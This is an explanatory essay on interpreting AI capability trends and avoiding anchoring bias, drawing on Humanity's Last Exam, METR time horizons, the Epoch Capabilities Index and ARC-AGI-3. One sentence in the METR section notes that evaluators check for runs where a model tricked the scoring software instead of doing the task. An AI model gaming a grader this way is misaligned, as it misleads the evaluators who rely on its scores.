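# Interpreting long-run capability trends in AI systems and avoiding anchoring bias

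## What a capability trend is and how anchoring distorts its reading

A capability trend in artificial intelligence is a record that lets people compare what AI systems could do at successive dates. Governments, companies and researchers use such records to judge how fast the field is moving and to plan for future systems. The records are hard to read, partly because the tests change from year to year, and partly because people hold on to the first number they learned about a subject, or to the latest one. Psychologists call this tendency anchoring. A starting value influences a later estimate more than its worth as evidence justifies.

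One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a test for language models that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, which range from mathematics to hummingbird anatomy and have short answers that software can grade. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found in *Humanity's Last Exam* that OpenAI's o1 answered 8.0% of the full set correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. By 1 April 2025, the best score on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) leaderboard was 18.6%.

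The 2026 scores are very different from these. In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluation company, with 55.5% on the text-only questions. In the autumn, the top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was 54.8% on the full set, plus or minus two points.

| Date | Questions | Evaluator | Best score |
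|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Full set | Phan and colleagues | 8.0% |
| Early 2025 | Text only | Phan and colleagues | 13.4% |
| 1 April 2025 | Text only | Scale AI | 18.6% |
| August 2026 | Text only | Artificial Analysis | 55.5% |
| Autumn 2026 | Full set | Scale Labs | 54.8% |

The 8.0% and 54.8% scores are the most comparable because both cover the full set and Scale was involved in both. The text-only scores come from evaluators that used different grading software, so a difference of a few points between them means little, but a gain of about 40 points is meaningful.

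Someone who remembers only the 8.0% will think models fail more than nine in ten expert questions, and will probably dismiss any account of a model doing expert work as hype. Someone who started following the subject in autumn 2026 and knows only the 54.8% may conclude that models have nearly caught up with specialists, and that a specialist could hand over the job. Scale Labs warns against that inference because a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with known answers, not the ability to do research unsupervised. The top entry also has a calibration error of 39%, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Neither person can tell how fast models are improving, because that requires at least two results and their dates.

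The first score of 8.0% was low partly because of how the organisers selected questions, as Phan and colleagues acknowledged. A question went to human review only if several leading models of the day failed it, or did no better than chance where it was multiple choice. This filter cut about 70,000 submissions to 13,000. A new model with no more knowledge than its predecessors but different blind spots would have scored better, so the 8.0% understated what the models of early 2025 could do on expert questions in general. Phan and colleagues also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so they did not treat the first score as a forecast. Only one entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard had passed 50% by autumn 2026, so they may have been too optimistic about the date, but they were much closer than anyone who expected the 8.0% to last.

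### The basic terms

*Capability* is what a system can do when tested under stated conditions. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably it succeeds over repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. A system can be capable of a task and still fail at it one time in five.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, so the term refers to different systems in 2025 and in 2026. Old and small models stay permanently on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which is why 22 of its 55 entries score below 10% and why the average entry doesn't show how capable frontier models are.

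A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators use to compare systems. A score depends on both the model and its *harness*, the software around the model in a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and retry rules. It also depends on *elicitation*, evaluators' efforts to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, reasoning settings and computing budget. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5 twice near the top, at 54.9% with its maximum reasoning effort and at 54.4% one setting lower. The entry for Claude Fable 5 lists an older model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback, so its 55.5% is the score of a two-model system. These differences of about half a point hardly matter, but the harness can matter far more on tasks that require tools or long stretches of work. A trend line that mixes harnesses will partly track the software around the models.

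*Saturation* is the point at which top scores are so near a benchmark's ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates systems. Humanity's Last Exam was created in response to saturation, after models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A benchmark's ceiling can be below 100%, because a model loses marks for correct answers wherever the answer key is wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam might be wrong, and the exam's own team partly reproduced the finding. The organisers now maintain a corrected version for use when frontier models reach what they call the noise ceiling of the original. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' index, documented in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, already uses a refined subset of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond and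 lists the original exam among its legacy tests.

### Linear and exponential growth

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same *amount* in each period, and exponential when it grows by the same *factor*. At the start the two can look identical. Suppose two quantities both begin at 10 and both reach 20 after a year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 10 a year | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
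| Doubles each year | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |

An observer who sees only the first two columns cannot tell which row they are in, but by year five the rows' values differ by a factor of more than five.

The usual way to express an exponential rate is the *doubling time*, the time in which a growing quantity doubles. If a quantity rises from *a* to *b* over a period *t*, then

doubling time = *t* × ln 2 / ln(*b*/*a*).

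A rise from 10 to 80 in twelve months is three doublings, which gives a doubling time of four months.

The formula can be applied to any two numbers, including numbers it does not suit. Between early 2025 and autumn 2026, about twenty months, the best full-set score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.0% to 54.8%. That is a factor of 6.85, or 2.8 doublings, which gives a doubling time of a little over seven months. One more doubling would put the score at 110%. Because the score cannot exceed 100%, its growth must eventually slow, regardless of how the models are changing. This is one reason researchers have built measures with no fixed maximum, such as the length of task that a model can complete (its time horizon) or a single index estimated from many benchmarks.

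### What the anchoring experiments found

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65.

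The wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so the entire 20-point gap is due to anchoring. The two starting values were 55 points apart, so the estimates moved by about 36% of that difference, compared with zero if there were no anchoring.

Tversky and Kahneman also found the effect when people produce the starting value themselves. They gave two groups five seconds to estimate the same product, written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for one group and in ascending order for the other. Nobody can finish in five seconds, so people multiply the first few numbers and guess the rest. The descending group, whose first few numbers gave a higher starting value, had a median estimate of 2,250, and the ascending group's median was 512. The right answer is 40,320, so both medians were far too low.

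Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later found a similar pattern when people generate the starting value themselves. People adjust until they reach the range of answers they find acceptable, then stop near its edge. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility, in which people who consider whether the anchor could be the answer think of facts that fit it, and those facts are still easy to recall when they make their estimate. Even an unbelievable anchor can have an effect. When Strack and Mussweiler asked people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, their average guess at his real age at death was 50, while people asked the same question about the age of 140 guessed 67 on average.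 Joseph Simmons and colleagues have since argued that both processes operate together. Another view is that anchors work by persuasion, so people resist the ones they distrust.

The accounts lead to different expectations about someone who remembers the 8.0% score. If people adjust too little, this person will move up from 8% and stop at the first figure that seems defensible, perhaps 25%. If selective accessibility is the cause, the remembered score will bring other failures to mind, such as the invented court citations of 2023, and the person will base their estimate on a biased sample of memories. In that case, deliberately raising the estimate would leave the sample biased.

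Anchoring is very robust for factual estimates. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues reran a set of classic psychology experiments in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants. Anchoring was among the strongest effects, and it was larger than in the original study. However, the anchors were true bounds. For instance, some participants were told that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away. Such a number carries some information, so it is sensible to give it some weight.

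The evidence for anchoring is much weaker when the numbers are visibly random. Dan Ariely and colleagues had people write down the last two digits of their social security number before bidding for wine, chocolate and computer equipment, and those with high digits bid 60% to 120% more than those with low ones. But Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) and Konstantinos Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) did not find the effect in pricing experiments that used openly random numbers, from a spreadsheet or a die.

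None of these people were forecasting AI, and we can't infer from a trivia quiz how large the effect is among professionals reading benchmark results. But an old benchmark score is more like Klein's bounds than a die roll. It is a real measurement, so readers have good reason to give it weight, which makes it hard to notice when they give it too much.

### Three other mistakes that look like anchoring

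Anchoring is only one reason a person might expect too little of AI. They might also revise their estimates too slowly, underestimate compounding, or not know about recent results. These causes can all produce the same low forecast, but each needs a different remedy.

Slow revision of beliefs is called *conservatism*. Ward Edwards described it in 1968 using experiments like the following. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people put the probability that this is the mostly red bag at about 0.7. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the four extra reds give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97.

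Conservatism is traditionally explained as anchoring on the initial 0.5, so the two biases are not sharply distinct, although Martin Hilbert has offered a rival explanation in which noise in memory blurs the evidence. Still, people in the bookbag experiment start from the correct value, 0.5, and revise it too little, whereas the starting value in the wheel experiment is uninformative. People do not always revise too little, however. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people underreact to modest evidence from large samples and overreact to striking evidence from small ones. An impressive demonstration of a new model is evidence of the second kind, so people may overreact to it.

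*Exponential-growth bias* is the habit of extending a curve as if it were closer to a straight line than it is. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people fast-growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue each one by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) found that households that misjudge compound interest more severely also borrow more and save less. Joris Lammers and colleagues (2020) found that Americans read the early spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear, although in their studies instructions did reduce the bias. A reader can make this error even with the whole series in view and no attachment to any one value in it, and can correct it by calculating the continuation instead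 of guessing. It is a mistake only where growth really is exponential, and someone who has learned to distrust straight lines can overcorrect, as the 110% exam score shows.

Another source of error is *outdated information*. *ReThinker*, a February 2026 paper on a method for scientific reasoning, describes most models as scoring below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, which was fair in early 2025. The same passage gives about 25% for xAI's Grok 4, so whoever wrote it evidently knew that the frontier had moved. Most likely, a sentence from the exam's early days was carried over into a later manuscript, so the error can be explained without a psychological bias.

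A person's response to a current figure shows whether they are anchored or were merely out of date. Someone who was merely out of date will learn of the 54.8%, drop the old number and reason from the new one, while an anchored person will accept the 54.8% but still guess too low about the next test.

### Why a base rate is a good place to start

A forecaster can still start from a number when that number is evidence, such as a *base rate*, which is the frequency of an outcome in a set of similar cases.

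In an invented example, a forecaster wants to know whether the top score on a new benchmark will at least double within a year. Top scores did so on six of ten comparable benchmarks, so the starting probability is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Two months later, a new model makes a large gain. If early gains of this size are twice as common on benchmarks where the top score goes on to double as on those where it does not, the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability 75%. A number from a roulette wheel would have left the odds at 1.5 to 1, because it is equally likely in either case.

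A starting value is a problem only when it gets more weight than the evidence justifies. A simple way to check for this is to imagine learning the same facts in a different order. Correct updating gives 75% whether the base rate or the new model came first. Likewise, two readers who learn of the 8.0% and the 54.8% in opposite orders, and who both know the dates, should expect the same thing. If they don't, at least one of them is anchored.

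Choosing a comparison class still takes judgement, and a bad choice can distort the reading of a trend as much as an arbitrary anchor can. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, filtered its questions against the models of the time, so it belongs with other benchmarks filtered this way, where first scores start artificially low.

### The two errors to avoid

One error is to let an early failure set the expectation for later models. The 8.0% was a correct measurement, but people kept citing it as if it described current systems, which is easy to do when a failure is reported without a date. Ignoring failures would also be a mistake, because a failure that persists across several generations of models is among the most useful facts a trend can contain. To know whether a failure has persisted, someone has to run the test again on newer models.

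The other error is to base expectations on a current success. People who pride themselves on avoiding the first error are probably the most prone to this one. A high score on hard questions doesn't guarantee reliability on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best models solved 96% to 98% of elementary prompts on a single try but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and close variants. A current success can also make a forecast too low. Someone who treats 54.8% as the level AI has reached, without considering where it stood twenty months earlier, will be as poorly prepared for the next result as someone still anchored to 8.0%.

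## Choosing what to measure and on what scale

Testing the claim that AI progress is fast requires knowing which tasks it refers to and what unit it uses. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The new model's horizon was around 16 hours, the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure at the time, and alarmed posts spread on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the same model was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.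 The chart and the index cover different tasks in different units, so both readings can be correct.

The choice of tasks can change a time horizon by a factor of 100. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. In a January 2026 summary of the results, Thomas Kwa of METR reported that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. On those figures, a model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only about two to six minutes in visual computer use.

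METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A growth rate measured on coding therefore can't be used as the growth rate for research.

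### Percentages and head-to-head ratings

The simplest scale is the percentage of tasks in a benchmark that a model gets right. Such scores are easy to check and explain, but they stop being informative once a benchmark saturates, and they are just as uninformative near 0%. In March 2023, according to Epoch AI data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Anyone who followed only GSM8K would have seen progress in mathematics nearly stop in 2023, when progress on the competition problems had hardly begun.

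Equal gains in percentage points can reflect unequal improvements. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has removed a fifth of its failures, while one that goes from 90% to 100% has removed all of them. The increase in capability behind each gain also depends on how hard the remaining questions were, which the percentage doesn't measure.

Head-to-head ratings have no ceiling. A judge compares two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a formula turns many such results into ratings. Under the Elo formula, which comes from chess,

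probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%, wherever on the scale the two models are. The method also works for essays and web designs, which have no answer key.

A rating based on head-to-head comparisons describes a model only in relation to its opponents. If judges prefer model A's essays to model B's 91% of the time, A may be a far better writer, or it may make the same arguments with fewer clumsy sentences. A judge who must choose will name a winner even when both answers are useless. Ratings therefore work well for finding out which model people prefer, but poorly for finding out whether either can do the job.

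### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The ECI is an attempt to keep the information in benchmark scores while escaping their ceilings. It borrows from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. In the ECI, the AI models are the test-takers and each whole benchmark is one item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that

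expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means that scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability, as happens when all of a benchmark's questions are about equally hard.

An invented example shows how this puts models that never took the same test on one scale. Let the slope be 1 for an easy benchmark and a hard one:

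| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

According to the formula, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 12% is 2 units below. The middle model's two scores therefore put the hard benchmark 4 units above the easy one. The old model is 1 unit below the easy benchmark and the new model is 1 unit above the hard one, so the new model is 6 units ahead of the old.

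Ho and colleagues did the same with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to reproduce all the scores as closely as possible. They left out models with three or fewer results because those would have overlapped too little with the rest. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

Neither the zero nor the size of the unit means anything. GPT-5's capability was 2.65 in the paper and is 150 in the index, because Epoch AI stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 150. It would be as wrong to call GPT-5 15% more capable as to call 23°C 15% hotter than 20°C. Differences do have a meaning. On any one benchmark, if the formula holds, a gain of ten ECI points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whether the model starts at 100 or at 140. The unequal steps of a percentage scale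 become more even as a result, as these 2025 figures from Epoch AI illustrate:

| Model | Version released | OTIS Mock AIME | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1% | 125.7 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 6% | 129.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73% | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 91% | 149.6 |

The step from GPT-4o to o1 was almost four times as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5 in percentage points, but only about a third larger on the index.

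The main weakness of the index is the assumption that one number can describe a model. In the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same ECI, 136.2 and 136.4, yet they scored 22% and 51% on the competition problems. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to beat the formula's predictions on a coding benchmark and fall short of them on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. A specialised model can have a low ECI and still be the best available in its field. Developers can also inflate a model's ECI by training for particular benchmarks. Because Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, a model's ECI can shift slightly years after its last test.

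### How METR estimates a time horizon

An ECI score means little to someone who has not used models with similar scores. METR wanted a scale that people could understand directly, so it chose the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the method, which has four steps.

The suite METR used in early 2026, before it added the longer tasks, had 228 tasks. METR researcher David Rein gave examples in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out which of several files probably contains a password takes a person a few seconds, and GPT-2 could do it in 2019. Writing a short script to process a data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes a specialist roughly eight hours.

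METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It discards the failures because, Rein says, people also fail when they get bored or have never used a particular tool. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timing and relies on an expert's estimate.

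METR gives the model the same instructions and a harness with tools, and runs it on each task about six to eight times. Software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring software instead of doing the task.

**Fitting a curve.** Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. METR summarises this pattern for each model with the equation

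log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task time).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 0 corresponds to 50%, positive values to more than 50% and negative values to less. The number *b* is the amount the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. A computer chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Suppose that for some model *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.5, with time in minutes:

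| Task time (minutes) | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Chance of success | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The 50% horizon is the time at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(*a*/*b*), or 64 minutes here. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which this model reaches at about nine minutes. Both horizons come from the same curve, so they are not independent measurements.

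A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can complete, expressed as the time the task would take a person. It does not measure how long the system can work alone, as many people assume. METR notes that when models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR compares the people whose times it uses to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone who already knows the code.

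The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on a single task can be very different. GPT-5's horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would not have changed the outcome for most of these tasks.

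### How precise a horizon is

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To calculate the interval, METR randomly resamples task families, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve and repeats the process many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

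The upper end of the interval is further from the estimate than the lower end because METR had few tasks long enough that the best models failed them. This problem grew with the next release, Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for that model, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could show where its limit was. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals imply, since the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, but Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead.

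The interval does not cover the choice of curve. In March 2026, after correcting an error that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter, METR tested how much other reasonable choices would matter:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| Other success curves, recent models | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
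| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most recent models |
| Errors in human times, frontier models | Perhaps down 30% (range 0–60%) | Perhaps up 20% (range 0–50%) |

The choice of curve matters this much because the standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which models sometimes fail. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks and the 80% point to shorter ones. METR showed this by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

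The 40% drop on private tasks came almost entirely from excluding a handful of published research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. Because a few tasks can move the leading model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, a single point at the top of the chart is a weak basis for conclusions.

Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest times in noisy data are usually overestimates, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably somewhat too long. Most of METR's alternative analyses still give horizons within the published intervals, mainly because those intervals are so wide.

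### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a move from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is fair only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, as the straight-line equation assumes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

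They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend wherever the data require. Their simpler version is

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × *f*(log₂(task time)),

where *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. Each AI has its own *a*, but all of them share *b* and *f*. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model and had too little data for that. A second version also estimates the difficulty of each task and allows for the similarity of tasks within a family, using item response theory.

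The shared curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. A model just good enough for two-minute tasks was therefore nearly good enough for half-hour tasks, and a small improvement could multiply its horizon several times. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement.

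To check that the bend was not an accident of the data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both their versions did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, although for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be conclusive. The gain came largely from GPT-4-era AIs, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding mainly changes how people should read the middle of the chart.

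Another of their results is more reassuring for METR. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability from the second version, suitably rescaled but not converted into human time through the curve, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. This may not continue, because difficulty might not rise steadily with human time on tasks that last weeks.

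### Whether capability has a natural scale

A more basic objection to every scale in this section is that general capability, unlike temperature, may have no scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts. Test results can rank models, but without such a scale they can't show that one advance is larger than another or that progress is accelerating, because any stretching of the axis that keeps the models in the same order is equally legitimate.

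The ECI and the time horizon illustrate the problem. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon, in minutes, is roughly e^(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is its capability on their original scale. Capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The formula gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 (*C* = 1.60) and about 3 hours for GPT-5 (*C* = 2.65). A steady climb in *C* therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, so much the same progress can look steady on a chart of *C* and explosive on a chart of the horizon.

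Treating hours as units of capability leads to strange conclusions. METR's estimates rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which would mean that one update added more capability than all previous AI progress. A logarithmic axis avoids this, but choosing one means assuming that every doubling adds the same amount of capability. The ECI's equal units similarly depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Its trend can also bend when the benchmarks change. People write new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and if those benchmarks favour what recent models are good at, the index will rise faster.

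Kwa replies that METR's main result doesn't require a precise scale. The horizons range over several orders of magnitude, so even large errors have little effect on the long-run slope. He gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon might be half a second or three seconds. Either way, the increase to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is enormous, between 14 and 16 doublings. ErnestScribbler (2026) supports this in an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

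This also answers part of Nathan Witkin's complaint in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were all twice as slow as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long, but the slope would be unchanged. The defence would fail if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. It also doesn't address Witkin's other complaint, that the tasks are contrived. They are scored automatically, they involve no other agents, and few penalize mistakes.

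Kwa's argument holds for his claim that the length of software tasks models can complete has grown exponentially over several years. It gives much less support to claims about a few months, because most of the change over that time is a single doubling, which a factor-of-two error could produce or hide. Kwa also relays a colleague's warning that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no human timings. No amount of data about software tasks can establish that capability in general is growing exponentially, because that depends on the scale used to measure it.

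### Which scale suits which question

People can usually replace a general question about capability with a narrower one that has a suitable scale. Some of these narrower questions are about money, which none of the four scales includes. For these, METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets, the AI achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300.

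| Question | Suitable scale | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model do this kind of task? | Percentage correct on a sample of such tasks | Scores near 0% or 100% hide differences between models |
| Whose essays or designs do people prefer? | Head-to-head rating | The preferred answer may still be a bad one |
| How far has the frontier moved across many subjects? | ECI | Only differences have a meaning, and specialists can score low |
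| How long are the software tasks that models can complete? | Time horizon, with its interval | Gains between 2 and 30 minutes look too large, and figures above 16 hours on the 228-task suite are unreliable |
| Is a model or a person cheaper for this work? | Expenditure horizon | The only trial so far covers one project |

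## Making results from different dates comparable

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests for AI, published two scores for OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra on the same set of puzzle games: 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between the two tests was the harness. Anyone measuring how much models have improved since the games appeared in March 2026 has to choose between these scores, and the wrong choice adds about 37 points that don't come from better models.

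Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out what a fair comparison has to hold constant. In slightly simplified notation,

score = *h*(*θ*; *b*, *v*, *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*,

where *θ* is the model's capability on the date of the test, *b* is the benchmark, *v* its version, *p* the harness and prompts, *r* the computing budget and *j* the scoring rule. The function *h* turns capability into a score under those conditions, and *ε* is random error. Costa does not estimate this equation. He calls it an accounting identity, and its use is as a list of suspects. If only the model differs between two dates, the change in score reflects the models. If anything else differs too, someone has to estimate its effect before drawing a line through the points.

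### Harness and computing budget

The puzzle games make up a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. Players get no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. For each level a model completes,

level score = (typical person's actions / model's actions)²,

with a cap for models that need fewer actions than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and an unfinished level earns nothing. At launch, the best frontier model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%.

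ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists Astra's scores at every reasoning setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compress long conversations. ARC Prize also tested the launch models through a minimal interface, so their 0.50% should be compared with the Standard harness score of 62.7%.

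TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two results came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch story made the same mistake. When both models are run on the Standard harness, the gain is still enormous, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Reasoning effort mattered almost as much as the harness. Within the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum, so a chart comparing one generation at low effort with the next at maximum could show a leap between two equally good models. The comparison with March is sound in this respect, because Opus 4.6 also ran at maximum effort. The effort setting needs to be recorded because a run's cost doesn't reliably indicate it. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and its run with no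 reasoning cost $49,791, perhaps because a model that misunderstands a game makes aimless moves for longer. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's published testing policy, so the cost of a given score can't be inferred from that limit.

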